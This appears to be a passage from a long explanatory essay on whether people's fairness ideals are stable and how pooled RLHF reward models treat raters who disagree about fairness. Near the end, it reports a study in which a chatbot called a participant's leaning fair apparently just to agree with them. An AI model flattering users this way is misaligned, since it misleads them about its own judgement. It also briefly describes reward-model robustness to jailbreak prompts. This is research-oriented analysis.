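Fehr and colleagues describe the distribution as remarkably stable. The same types appear in both years, in a similar order of size, but the selfish group grew from 46 to 75 people, so at least 29 people must have changed type. The number could be much higher, because moves in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. The table is evidence that population shares are stable, but it doesn't show much about whether individuals kept their type.

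Neither study measured fairness ideals. The researchers did not vary whether luck or performance had caused an inequality, so an altruist in either study could be an egalitarian, a meritocrat or a libertarian. Even the inequality-averse Swiss may not be egalitarians, since nobody had earned the money they divided. The results suggest that attitudes to other people's income can last for months, which makes it more plausible that fairness ideals can too.

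### Do people come in distinct types?

Both research teams also found that describing people with three types loses very little compared with estimating each person's preferences separately. Bruhin and colleagues predicted whether students would share money with someone who had trusted them with it. Personality, cognitive skills and demographic information explained 5.9 percent of the variance in these choices. Adding predictions based on the students' types raised this to 34.9 percent, and adding each student's individual estimates as well raised it only to 37.4 percent.

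Fehr and colleagues tried to predict the exact division, out of seven, that people would choose in new questions. Across four data sets, predictions based on three types of people were right 67 to 73 percent of the time, and predictions based on separate estimates for each person were right 68 to 70 percent of the time. Treating everyone as an average person was right 49 to 65 percent of the time, and random guessing would be right 14 percent of the time.

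This is good evidence that a few types can be a useful summary, but weaker evidence that people really come in a few distinct kinds. Even if preferences varied smoothly from person to person, three groups could predict as well as hundreds of separate estimates, because individual estimates contain a lot of noise and grouping similar people averages some of it out. The predictions also concerned other choices that people made in the same session or survey, so they do not test whether a type lasts.

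Fehr and colleagues have a more direct argument for three types. In all four datasets, allowing a second and a third group greatly reduced the distance between people's answers and their group's average, while a fourth reduced it little further. However, the Zurich students did not divide into the same three types as the Swiss adults. Inequality-averse people were the largest group among the adults, but Bruhin and colleagues found no such type among the students. The samples and methods differed, and either could be the reason.

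### Fairness ideals during the pandemic

In *Fairness and Support for Welfare Policies*, Harrs and Sterba (2023) measured the fairness ideals of 499 Americans in May 2020 and again between September 2021 and January 2022. Each time, participants acted as spectators for two workers with 4 dollars between them, once in a luck treatment and once in a merit treatment.

Each person made both decisions, so Harrs and Sterba could classify individuals. They counted only exactly equal splits as equal.

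| Fairness ideal | May 2020 | September 2021 to January 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 12.6% | 15.2% |
| Meritocratic | 49.3% | 53.1% |
| Libertarian | 5.4% | 4.8% |
| None of these | 32.6% | 26.9% |

The overall distribution of categories did not change significantly during a period that included the pandemic, mass unemployment and a disputed presidential election, but only 47.7 percent of people were in the same category both times. About 37 percent would have matched even if the two classifications were unrelated, mostly because so many people count as meritocrats. A person's earlier category was therefore only modestly useful for predicting their later one.

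Harrs and Sterba note that almost nobody moved between the egalitarian and libertarian categories. Three people did, but both groups are so small that chance alone would produce only about seven such moves. The low number is therefore weak evidence that the categories captured something lasting.

They attribute most of the switching to measurement error, for three reasons. People's categories from 2020 predicted their 2021 views on welfare policy almost as well as their newer categories did. If people had adopted new ideals, the newer categories should have predicted those views clearly better. Changes in people's spectator choices were also unrelated to losing income or a job, and switching category was not associated with a meaningful change in policy views. The first reason seems the strongest. The other two rest on finding no relationship, and a real one would be easy to miss when the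 categories are this noisy and only 78 people lost a job or their main source of income.

If measurement error is the whole explanation, the error must be very large. Suppose that nobody's ideal changed, and that each classification either identified it correctly or assigned a category at random in line with the overall shares. To produce the observed 47.7 percent, the classifications would have to identify the true category only about 41 percent of the time and be random otherwise. People would then have lasting ideals, but two choices would seldom reveal them reliably.

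When Harrs and Sterba used people's categories from both surveys, they explained 50 to 70 percent more of the variance in policy views than with one survey, evidently because some of the noise averages out. Even so, they explained only about 9 percent of the variance in total.

The categories may be part of the problem. A meritocrat who gives the less productive worker 1.90 dollars becomes an egalitarian by giving 10 cents more. In the full sample of 1,975, the meritocrats clustered around giving that worker nothing, 50 cents, 1 dollar or 1.50 dollars. Those who gave 1.50 were closer to the egalitarians than to the meritocrats who gave nothing. People who fitted none of the ideals were more scattered. Their largest cluster, who moved 1 dollar in both cases, made up only about 3 percent of the sample. Harrs and Sterba acknowledge that the types may be less discrete than researchers had thought.

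Researchers can instead give each person a score, such as the difference between how much they redistribute after a lottery and after a contest of performance. A small change in someone's choices then changes their score only slightly, even if it would move them from one ideal to another. Harrs and Sterba used this score to check their main results.

### Changes in circumstances and presentation

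Other studies suggest that some of the movement is a real change in what people treat as fair. In *Moral Consequences of Becoming Unemployed* (2016), Barr, Miller and Ubeda followed the same people over time and found that losing a job made people less accepting of inequality based on merit. A rater who loses a job could likewise start to judge answers about pay differently.

Harrs and Sterba mention another experiment, in which Cappelen and other colleagues reminded some Americans of the pandemic during its first weeks. The reminder made people more tolerant of inequality due to luck but did not change their beliefs about what causes inequality. Harrs and Sterba ran a similar test, asking people to write about a time during the pandemic when they had either a lot of control over their lives or none. This did not significantly change people's fairness ideals, but the sample was large enough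 to detect only sizeable effects. The two experiments used different reminders and measures, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

The way researchers present a choice can affect what people choose at least as much as events in their lives do. In a spectator study from Bergen, making the option of no redistribution more salient raised the share of people who chose it from 12.3 to 38.0 percent. If everyone who chose that option is classed as a libertarian, the change in presentation roughly tripled the share of libertarians. Many of these people probably had no firm view of fairness, or were reluctant to interfere, and took the option that the instructions made prominent, rather than adopting a new view while reading them. Belguise and colleagues suspected a similar reluctance to interfere among their Chinese students.

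A 2022 study found that fairness judgements also change with the unit of measurement. The same difference can look large in one unit and small in another. A person with a precise and settled rule for dividing money would give the same answer in either unit. Many people seem to have a general sense of what is fair and work out the details from whatever the question draws their attention to.

These findings also affect how to read the retests. Researchers usually repeat a question in the same words, so people who follow the same cue both times will look consistent. An ideal someone really holds should also survive a change of wording, which a standard retest does not check. Raters would take their cues from the two answers on the screen. An answer that opens with "you don't have to change anything" might win votes from raters who would have preferred an equal split if the other answer had argued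 for it more vividly.

### When beliefs look like ideals

People can also appear to hold a different ideal because they hold different beliefs about the facts. Harrs and Sterba describe this with a simple model. Let b be a person's belief about what causes inequality, from 0 if they think it is all merit to 1 if they think it is all luck. Let F(b) be the fraction of inequality that they think society should remove. The ideals then imply:

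$$F_{\text{egalitarian}}(b) = 1 \qquad F_{\text{libertarian}}(b) = 0 \qquad F_{\text{meritocratic}}(b)\ \text{rises with}\ b,\ \text{reaching}\ 1\ \text{at}\ b=1$$

A meritocrat who thinks inequality is entirely due to luck would remove all of it, as an egalitarian would. One who thinks it is entirely due to merit might remove none, like a libertarian. So a person's opinion about a tax doesn't reveal their fairness ideal unless we also know what they think causes the inequality.

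The survey data largely match this. Egalitarians supported welfare policies more than libertarians did, by about 0.8 standard deviations, and meritocrats were in between on average. But meritocrats who blamed luck for inequality supported these policies as much as egalitarians did, while those who credited merit opposed them at least as much as libertarians did. The model is still too simple. It implies that egalitarians' support doesn't depend on their beliefs about luck and merit, yet egalitarians who believed more in merit supported redistribution somewhat less. These beliefs also mattered about as much for libertarians as for meritocrats, though the sample included only 104 libertarians.

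Harrs and Sterba's *Fairness and Support for Redistribution*, a later paper that adds five European countries, reports the same basic pattern. Support for taxes and transfers differs greatly between people with different ideals, and beliefs in merit predict this support strongly among meritocrats but less well among others. Because these comparisons are between people, they show that both ideals and beliefs matter, but not which of them changes over time.

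Between the pandemic panel's two surveys, people's belief that merit causes inequality fell by about 0.1 standard deviations, while the distribution of ideals stayed much the same. The fall was barely significant, but in the much larger General Social Survey, the share of Americans who said that hard work matters most for getting ahead also dropped, from 72.3 percent in 2018 to 63.0 percent in 2022. Panel participants who came to believe less in merit also tended to become more supportive of welfare policies.

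The writing task provides some evidence about the cause. People who recalled having no control over their lives scored 0.40 points lower on a ten-point scale of belief in merit than people who recalled having a lot. The effect had disappeared by the second survey. Harrs and Sterba conclude that changes in beliefs, not in ideals, explain the change in support for welfare. This is reasonable for the population as a whole but less certain for individuals, because the study's measure of ideals was too noisy to rule out moderate changes.

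Beliefs can affect choices even in a spectator experiment if people don't know what caused the inequality. In *A Meritocratic Origin of Egalitarian Behaviour* (2022), Cappelen, Mollerstrom, Reme and Tungodden found that meritocrats who are unsure whether merit or luck decided the outcome move towards equal shares. How far they move depends on whether they care more about the chance of making a mistake or the size of the mistake.

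The two workers and their 6 dollars illustrate this. Suppose a meritocrat thinks that 3 and 3 is fair after a lottery and that 5 and 1 is fair if performance decided. They don't know which it was, but believe that performance decided with probability p. If they minimise the expected square of their error, so that large errors count for much more than small ones, they give the worker who received the money

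$$3(1-p) + 5p = 3 + 2p$$

dollars. At p = 0.5 they choose 4 and 2, which is neither of the divisions they consider fair. If the harm of an error is simply proportional to its size, they choose whichever division is more likely to be fair. With p at 0.4 they would split the money equally, and nobody could tell them apart from an egalitarian by that choice.

In their first survey, Harrs and Sterba included a third decision in which the cause of the inequality was ambiguous. Most people redistributed the average of the amounts they had chosen after the lottery and after the performance contest. The formula predicts this for someone who considers both causes equally likely. A meritocrat who gave the less productive worker 1 dollar and the unlucky worker 2 dollars would give 1.50 dollars in the ambiguous case, with no change in their ideal.

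Many questions people ask an AI assistant resemble the ambiguous case. Someone might ask whether it is fair that an executive earns a hundred times as much as a cleaner, without saying why the gap exists. A rater who prefers an answer in favour of redistribution might be an egalitarian, or a meritocrat who thinks executives are mostly lucky. The difference matters if new evidence shows that the gap is not mostly due to luck, because that should change the meritocrat's judgement but not the egalitarian's.

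Asking raters what they think causes inequality doesn't help much in identifying their fairness ideals. Libertarians in the survey believed most in merit and egalitarians least, but differences in ideals accounted for only 3.8 percent of the variation in beliefs. A better method is to state the cause and ask the same person about more than one case, as Harrs and Sterba did.

### How far stability is shown

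The evidence of stability is strongest for the share of people who hold each ideal. In the American panel, that mix hardly changed in about a year and a half. The types in the Swiss study, which describe a different trait, were broadly similar after three years. A company that recruited raters the same way and kept the same question wording each year could reasonably expect a similar mix of ideals. People's ranks relative to one another are less stable when researchers rely on a single answer, though better measurement would probably help.

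It is plausible but unproven that individuals hold lasting fairness ideals. The study of students in Zurich shows that researchers can classify most people consistently over three months if they observe more than a hundred choices from each. None of the studies described here has tested fairness ideals for the same consistency, using many cases that state the cause, varied wording and a gap of months between tests. Until one does, it would be a mistake to treat a rater as permanently egalitarian or libertarian on the basis of two or three answers.

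## What does a single reward model learn from raters who disagree about fairness?

A single reward model learns one ranking of the answers to each question. With two answers, the one that more raters prefer gets the higher score. If raters held fairness ideals in the same proportions as American or Norwegian adults, the model would rank answers about the two workers as a meritocrat would, even though fewer than half of the raters would be meritocrats. Training on these scores can then produce a model that recommends the majority's preferred answer almost every time, even when that majority is modest. With three or more answers, the ranking also depends on which answers the developer showed the raters.

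### Two questions and three groups of raters

Suppose raters compare two answers to the question about the 6 dollars. The equal-split answer recommends 3 dollars each. The larger-share answer says the worker who received the money should keep more than half. Egalitarians prefer the equal split in both versions, and libertarians prefer the larger share in both. Meritocrats prefer the equal split only after a lottery.

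Suppose also that raters always follow their ideal and never slip, and that they hold the ideals in the proportions that the 2020 study estimated for spectators. The table leaves out people who fitted none of the ideals and rescales the rest to 100 percent. With two answers and plenty of data, a Bradley-Terry model reproduces the raters' choices exactly, so if a share p prefers the equal split, the gap between the scores is

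$$r_{\text{equal}} - r_{\text{larger}} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

| | United States | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian raters | 18.6% | 38.7% |
| Meritocratic raters | 45.6% | 46.2% |
| Libertarian raters | 35.8% | 15.0% |
| Prefer the equal split after a lottery | 64.2% | 85.0% |
| Score gap after a lottery | +0.58 | +1.73 |
| Prefer the equal split after a contest | 18.6% | 38.7% |
| Score gap after a contest | −1.48 | −0.46 |

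These gaps are illustrative calculations, not measurements of a real reward model. In both countries, the model ranks the equal split higher after a lottery and the larger share higher after a contest, as a meritocrat would. But about 54 percent of raters in each country disagree with one of these rankings. Egalitarians prefer the equal split even after a contest, and libertarians prefer the larger share even after a lottery.

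Meritocrats have an advantage because their view lies between the other two. They agree with egalitarians about luck and with libertarians about performance, so they are in the majority on both questions unless one of those groups is a majority by itself. A pool of 49 percent egalitarians, 49 percent libertarians and 2 percent meritocrats would still produce the meritocratic ranking, although the reward gaps would be only 0.04.

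A libertarian majority would reverse the ranking after a lottery. If 55 percent of raters were libertarians, which may be realistic for China or India, only 45 percent would prefer the equal split and the gap would be −0.20. The model would rank the larger share first in both versions. Mixing these raters with an equal number of Norwegians would lower the libertarian share to 35 percent and restore the meritocratic ranking, so the ranking would depend on where the developer recruited raters.

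The scores don't show that the raters disagree in principle, because the model would learn exactly the same score gaps if every American rater were a meritocrat who picked the wrong answer 35.8 percent of the time after a lottery and 18.6 percent of the time after a contest.

Leaving out unclassified people also affects the result. Of all the American spectators, 53.5 percent split the money equally after the lottery, which gives a reward gap of only 0.14. Leaving out unclassified people would change the ranking for the MBA students whom Preuss and colleagues studied. Among the students who fitted an ideal, 58 percent would prefer the equal split after a lottery. But 44 percent of all the students fitted none, and many of those moved some money while leaving the lottery winner ahead. The estimated shares imply that only about a third of all the students split the money equally after a lottery,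 assuming that few favoured the less productive worker after a contest. A reward model trained on the whole group would therefore favour giving the lottery winner the larger share.

### From a majority to near certainty

The policy can exaggerate the raters' majority. If the starting model is equally likely to give either answer, the best policy under KL-penalised training gives them with odds of

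$$\frac{\pi(\text{equal})}{\pi(\text{larger})} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With β at 1, the policy recommends the equal split after a lottery 64.2 percent of the time, matching the share of American raters who prefer it. Lowering β to 0.1 raises the raters' odds, 1.79 to 1, to the tenth power, which gives about 344 to 1. The policy then recommends the equal split 99.7 percent of the time, even though 36 percent of raters disagree.

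The same happens to egalitarians in Norway, who make up 38.7 percent of the raters. With β at 0.1, the policy would give their answer only 1 percent of the time after a performance contest.

This calculation is also only illustrative, because real training stops before it reaches the best policy, the starting model already favors some answers over others, and developers may rescale the scores. The percentage also depends on the raters. If they matched American spectators as a whole, 53.5 percent of whom split the money equally, the policy would recommend the equal split 80 percent of the time. But if the starting model gives both answers equally often, any β below 1 makes the majority's answer more common in the policy than among the raters.

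### Three or more answers

With two answers, the reward model at least records correctly how many raters prefer each, but with three it may be unable to. Suppose the answers to the lottery question are 3-3, 4-2, and 6-0. Egalitarians and meritocrats rank them in that order, and libertarians in the opposite order. So 64.2 percent of the American raters prefer 3-3 to 4-2, 4-2 to 6-0, and 3-3 to 6-0.

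Bradley-Terry scores can't match all of these percentages because the gap between the extremes must equal the sum of the two smaller gaps. Two gaps of about 0.58 make 1.17, which predicts that 76 percent prefer 3-3 to 6-0, but only 64 percent do. The closest fit predicts about 60 percent for each neighbouring pair and 69 percent for the extremes. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that a single Bradley-Terry model can't represent a mixture of different Bradley-Terry models.

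What the model learns instead is the subject of a theorem by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They study what they call hidden context, meaning anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the model's input, such as a rater's fairness ideal. They prove that the learned scores rank answers by their Borda count, named after a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another answer:

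$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \succ b)$$

Here 𝒜 is the set of possible answers. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs of answers drawn uniformly at random, a model that can give each answer any score, and a small penalty on large scores. A real reward model is trained on limited data and gives similar texts similar scores, so it will follow the rule only approximately.

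The Borda count favours the majority's choice when there are two answers, but with more, an answer can win because it does very well against weak competitors. Suppose raters see three answers to the lottery question: the equal split, a well-written case for letting the winner keep the money, and a clumsy draft of the same case. The 64.2 percent who are egalitarians or meritocrats rank the equal split first, and the libertarians rank it last. Everyone prefers the well-written case to the clumsy one.

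The equal split wins 64.2 percent of its comparisons. The well-written case wins 35.8 percent against the equal split and 100 percent against the clumsy draft, for an average of 67.9 percent. The well-written case therefore gets the higher score, by about 0.11, even though nearly two thirds of raters would choose the equal split over it. Removing the clumsy draft reverses the ranking without any change in the raters' preferences.

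Shirali and colleagues show that DPO has the same problem and that more data doesn't solve it. Their version of the theorem allows some answers to appear more often than others. In the example above, the well-written case would overtake the equal split once clumsy drafts made up more than about 28 percent of the answers shown to raters.

The paper tested how often this could matter in practice, using 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. It estimated how much different groups of Americans liked each option, then varied how often the options would appear in comparisons. Changing these frequencies could change the ranking for 306 questions (20 percent) and the top option for 136. In half of the cases, shifting less than 23 percent of the sampling probability from some options to others was enough. The exact rate may not carry over to RLHF, because the test used survey questions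 with estimated rewards rather than chatbot answers rated in pairs.

The rule also gives raters a reason to misreport their views, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. With the answers 3-3, 4-2 and 6-0, the equal split ranks first if all raters answer honestly. But if the libertarians pretend to prefer 4-2 to 6-0, then 4-2 wins every comparison with 6-0 and 35.8 percent of those with 3-3. Its average rises to 67.9 percent and it overtakes the equal split, which libertarians like less. This would take many raters who knew how the others were likely to vote, so it is more plausible for an organised group than for ordinary paid raters.

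### Why comparisons hide the strength of a preference

Comparisons don't contain enough information for the reward model to learn the average reward instead. Someone might want it to learn that average so that raters who care more about a question count for more.

If raters never make mistakes, someone who finds the equal split slightly better than the alternative makes the same choice as someone who finds it far better. Suppose the 64.2 percent of Americans who prefer the equal split after a lottery consider it better by 1 point, while the other 35.8 percent, the libertarians, consider it worse by 1 point. The equal split is then 0.28 points better on average. If the libertarians consider it worse by 3 points instead, the dataset is the same, but the equal split is 0.43 points worse on average.

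Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this problem is general. An algorithm can rank answers differently from their average reward across raters, no matter how many comparisons it receives and even if the raters make no errors. They also show that the Borda count replaces each person's reward for an answer with the answer's percentile among all the answers. A libertarian who already ranks an answer first therefore can't raise its percentile by caring about it more.

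In Siththaranjan and colleagues' main example, a company trains an assistant for students applying to college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. The assistant learns to mention the grant less, which is slightly more convenient for the majority but much worse for the students who need it. Giving more weight to stronger preferences would help here, but the researchers warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

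Real raters are not perfectly consistent, and a person who feels strongly should make the same choice more reliably than one who is nearly indifferent. Shirali and colleagues prove that these differences in consistency are not enough to learn the ranking of answers by average reward without information about the raters. Their result holds whenever there are at least two answers, at least two types of rater, and choice probabilities that change continuously with the reward gap.

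An example shows why. Suppose 60 percent of all choices favour the equal split, and consider two possible explanations:

- Every rater picks the equal split 60 percent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each person's reward gap is +0.41, and so is the average.
- Three quarters of the raters pick it 80 percent of the time, a gap of +1.39, and the rest pick it once in a thousand times, a gap of −6.91. The average is −0.69.

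Anonymous data look the same whether everyone is mildly in favour or the raters are divided, but a developer who knows which choices came from the same person can tell the two cases apart. When people answer the same question twice, their two answers agree 52 percent of the time if everyone is mildly in favour, and 76 percent if the raters are divided. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of choices by the same person to estimate how much reward gaps vary between people, and use that estimate to correct DPO. The correction is approximate, but it requires only a label linking each rater's answers.

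They also considered a much richer dataset in which every type of rater judges every pair. A modified DPO can find the best policy for the average reward, but it uses only the pairs on which all the types agreed. With more than three types, they prove that any consistent method of this kind has to discard the disagreements. If raters followed their fairness ideals without error, discarding disagreements would remove the lottery question from the dataset, because egalitarians and libertarians would never agree about it. An alternative is to learn a separate reward for each type and average the rewards.

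The modified method helped in a test with simulated raters who preferred long, short or medium-length text. A reward model trained on unanimous judgements agreed with the average reward in 93.9 percent of test cases, compared with 89.6 percent for a standard reward model, so standard training lost fairly little by ignoring the disagreement. Unanimous judgements were possible because the simulated raters sometimes departed from their own preferences.

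The strength ratings that some interfaces collect could provide part of the missing information, but one rater's "much better" may mean the same as another's "slightly better".

### What a minority loses

Not knowing the average reward is one problem. Another is how far the single model lies from what each group wants. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, study this by dividing raters into groups, each with its own Bradley-Terry reward model. The pooled model learns the average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by how much of the data each group supplies. If φ* stands for the parameters of the pooled model and φ*ᵤ for those of group u's own model, the distance between them is at least

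$$\|\phi^* - \phi_u^*\| \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}$$

Here ηᵤ is group u's share of the data, and D is an upper limit on the size of the numbers that describe an answer. ε measures how distinctive group u is. It is the difference between how u and another group j choose, minus the largest difference between j and any group other than u. The pooled model must therefore be far from a group that is both small and distinctive.

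Their main theorem, which they call an impossibility result, extends this to the policy. The policy trained on pooled data scores worse on group u's own rewards than the best policy for u, by an amount at least proportional to ε(1 − ηᵤ). This lower bound grows as β falls, which matches the earlier arithmetic, where a smaller β pushed the probability of the minority's answer closer to zero.

The theorem applies only if ε is positive. Suppose we measure the difference between two groups by the share of the two worker questions on which they disagree. Egalitarians and libertarians disagree on both, and each group disagrees with meritocrats on one. For egalitarians and for libertarians, ε can then be one half. For meritocrats it is never positive, because whichever group we compare them with, the third group is further from that group than meritocrats are. So the theorem guarantees a loss only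 for egalitarians and libertarians, whose preferences the pooled model overrides.

The result is unsurprising in one sense, since no single answer can recommend both 3-3 and 6-0. It shows that one policy can't serve every group as well as a model made just for that group would, but that policy may still be a reasonable compromise.

An experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues is more worrying because the groups' preferences were compatible. A majority preferred positive film reviews and cared little about length, while a minority preferred short reviews and cared little about tone. A short, positive review would have satisfied both, but the trained model wrote very positive reviews that did not reflect the minority's preference for brevity. They propose fitting several reward models and then protecting the group that fares worst.

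### Predicting a spread of scores

A developer can keep a single reward model and still have it show where raters disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. In one version, the model gives each answer a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

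$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

Another version divides the possible scores into steps and predicts a probability for each. In both versions, the spread of scores is meant to remain even with unlimited data, because it represents differences in hidden context.

The researchers tested the method on comparisons that Anthropic had collected under two sets of instructions. Some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, but the model's input didn't include which instructions a rater had followed. The share of the variation in scores that the answers themselves explain, r², was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. The other version also gave its lowest value, 0.41, for the combined data. The method therefore detected that something was missing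 from the input without anyone specifying what it was.

The spread of predicted scores can also help against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response above the safe one for 25.1 percent of the jailbreak prompts in the test. Ranking answers by a very low point in their predicted range reduced this to 13.4 percent with the stepwise version and 20.3 percent with the version based on a mean and standard deviation. Accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2 to about 66 percent.

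The same approach could flag the lottery question as disputed, but the model can't learn the spread from a single pair of answers. If 64.2 percent prefer the equal split, the fraction inside Φ is 0.36, which could come from a small difference in means with little spread or a large difference with a lot of spread. The model needs comparisons with other answers to tell these apart.

The spread also doesn't show why the scores vary, because both careless and principled raters can widen it. The model treats the scores of different answers as independent, so it can't learn that the people who dislike the equal split after a lottery also dislike it after a contest. The model might show that a question is contested, but it can't identify the three ideals.

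Ranking answers by a low percentile of their scores, not the average, would also change which answer wins. Suppose the equal split scores 1 with the 64.2 percent who like it and −1 with everyone else, while a 4-2 compromise scores 0 with everyone. The equal split has the higher average, but the compromise scores higher at the 10th percentile. The same rule might favour a vague answer that offends nobody and doesn't tell the user what to do.

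### Weighting raters by reliability

A different repair keeps one reward but gives raters different weights. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) assume that all raters share one true reward function and differ in how closely their choices follow it. A rater with characteristics x prefers A to B with probability

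$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\sigma(x)\,(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Here σ(x) is a reliability scale, not a standard deviation. A high value means the rater nearly always picks the answer with the higher reward, and zero means they choose at random. Liu and colleagues interpret a value of zero or less as a sign of non-expert or even adversarial behaviour. They estimate the reward and the scale together, adjusting each in turn.

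This makes sense when there is a right answer. If raters compare solutions to a mathematics problem, a developer should give less weight to raters who often choose the wrong one. A developer who uses the same method for questions about fairness can mistake a minority's ideal for an error.

Suppose the dataset contains only the lottery question, the majority's choices determine the shared reward, and the rater characteristics show who is libertarian. The equal split then gets the higher reward, and the libertarians, who never choose it, get a negative scale. In training, a negative scale reverses the effect of a person's choices, so each time a libertarian rejects the equal split, its reward goes up.

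With both questions in the dataset, the shared reward might follow the meritocratic ranking. An egalitarian would then agree with it after a lottery and disagree with it after a contest. If the two reward gaps are equally large, the best-fitting scale for an egalitarian is exactly zero, and the same is true for a libertarian. The method would then treat the choices of both groups, who make up 54 percent of the American raters, as random.

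The fit could also settle on a shared reward that favours the equal split in both versions, which would make egalitarians look perfectly reliable, libertarians adversarial and meritocrats random. With equal gaps, this reward would fit the American data better than the meritocratic one, because it leaves 46 percent of raters looking random instead of 54 percent. A scale can stretch, shrink or reverse the shared ranking, but it can't change a rater's view about luck without also changing their view about performance.

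The problem gets worse if the scale depends on contextual information such as age and gender, which Liu and colleagues suggest using. If people in one demographic group held libertarian ideals more often than others, the model could mark the whole group as less rational, including members who agreed with the majority.

The method also provides confidence intervals for the reward. Unlike the spread in distributional preference learning, these measure uncertainty in estimating a single shared reward. In simulations, the average interval for a parameter shrank from 2.55 with 200 comparisons to 1.26 with 600, and about 95 percent of the intervals contained the true value, as intended. The simulated raters all shared one reward. If people disagree about what is fair, more data would narrow the intervals around a shared reward that doesn't exist.

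### When one reward model is enough

One reward model is enough if the ideals lead to the same recommendation, as they do when two people made the same investment and had the same luck. One model can also handle some disagreements about facts. Meritocrats who disagree about why an executive earns more than a cleaner may agree on what is fair once the prompt states the reason, and the model can then learn a different score for each reason.

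A single reward model may also be enough if disagreement is mostly noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, except for some unusual distributions, standard preference learning ranks answers by average reward if people's deviations from the average are independent across answers and have the same distribution for each answer. Slips and passing moods might roughly satisfy this condition. Differences in fairness ideals don't, because they link a rater's deviations across answers. After a lottery, a libertarian who scores the equal split unusually low will score the larger share unusually high.

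Finally, a developer may want only the majority's view. A single model provides it when there are two answers to choose between, but the developer still has to decide whether users should see the majority's answer 64 percent or 99.7 percent of the time. With more than two answers, the developer also has to control which ones raters compare, because the Borda count can differ from the majority's preference.

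### How language models divide resources

If pooled training worked as in the arithmetic, assistants trained on ratings mostly from Americans or Norwegians should divide money like meritocrats. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have tested how language models divide resources, but they do not yet show whether this prediction is right.

*Human Oversight of AI Redistributive Decisions* (Paoli, 2026), registered in August 2026, describes the closest test. In this experiment, 300 human spectators and 300 AI agents each decide about one pair of workers after a lottery and another pair after a contest. They can leave the earnings at 4 and 0 dollars or change them to 2 and 2. This would show directly whether the AI's choices depend on luck and merit as a meritocrat's do, but the experiment was registered before the data were collected, so there are no results yet. It mainly tests whether people overrule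 an AI more readily than they overrule another person, which they did not do in Paoli's first study.

Several other experiments found that models favour equality, but they didn't separate the fairness ideals. In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026), 11 models made medical decisions in which ethical principles conflicted. All of them chose justice most often, usually by distributing resources equally and less often by giving more to people in greater need. A meritocrat might also have chosen equal shares, because nobody had earned a treatment by working harder, so the models may be less egalitarian than they look.

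Models also tend to share in the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split money with another. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) found that models often strongly preferred fairness, but that the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) had a significant effect. *Uncovering the Fairness of AI* (Dodivers and Rafaï, 2025) varied how much the recipient gained from each unit given away. ChatGPT-3.5 seemed to choose equal splits because they are an obvious focal point, while ChatGPT-4o's choices fitted altruism better than a dislike of inequality. An equal split is therefore weak evidence that a language model, or a person, holds an egalitarian ideal.

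Generosity can also be strategic. *How does AI Distribute the pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) used the ultimatum game, in which the other player can reject an offer and leave both with nothing. Some models made very generous offers, but their reasoning showed they were responding to the risk of rejection. A spectator faces no such risk, so spectator experiments are better suited to this question.

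Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, report that several leading models, when told to be fair, tended to increase total welfare instead of distributing benefits equally. Most spectators in the 2020 study, by contrast, gave up some of the total for equality after a lottery. The finding about models doesn't count directly against the meritocratic prediction, because it concerns the choice between total welfare and equal benefits, not the difference between luck and performance.

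Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, gave seven models the same sequences of questions that 150 people had answered. Each participant imagined being one of four pirates dividing ten items of treasure, and judged whether their share was acceptable or whether to swap it for another. The models matched individual people's answers in only 55 to 67 percent of cases, and larger models were not consistently closer to people. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model tested, matched 61 percent.

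The models generally applied stricter standards than people did. They strongly favoured allocations in which nobody would prefer another person's share, and were less willing than people to accept weaker guarantees. They were also more self-interested in one respect, because they almost never accepted a swap that helped someone else at their own expense, while people sometimes did. Han and colleagues did not test allocations based on need or merit.

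Their attempt to make the models more like people is more relevant to pooled training. They fine-tuned two models on the human judgements, and the models improved mainly by giving the most common human answer, without reproducing the variety of people's answers. This was supervised training on a small dataset, without a reward model, but it led to a similar loss of minority views.

An assistant's answers may also depend on who is asking. In transcripts from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), people discussed with a chatbot how to divide earnings when there was a 25 percent chance that luck alone had decided the outcome. When a participant leaned towards rewarding the winner, the chatbot called this fair or consistent with their reasoning. These replies sound meritocratic, but the chatbot may only have been agreeing with the participant. A test of a model's own choices therefore has to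 keep the user's opinion hidden from the model.

If a model did divide money like a meritocrat, it could have learned to do so from the text it was first trained on, from examples written by the developer's staff, or from written rules about fairness, rather than from pooled ratings. To isolate the effect of the raters, researchers could train two reward models on the same prompts and answers, one with a libertarian majority among the raters and one without. If the arithmetic is right, the two models should score different divisions highest in the lottery but the same division highest in the contest.

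## How does a mixture of reward models work, and what data does it need?

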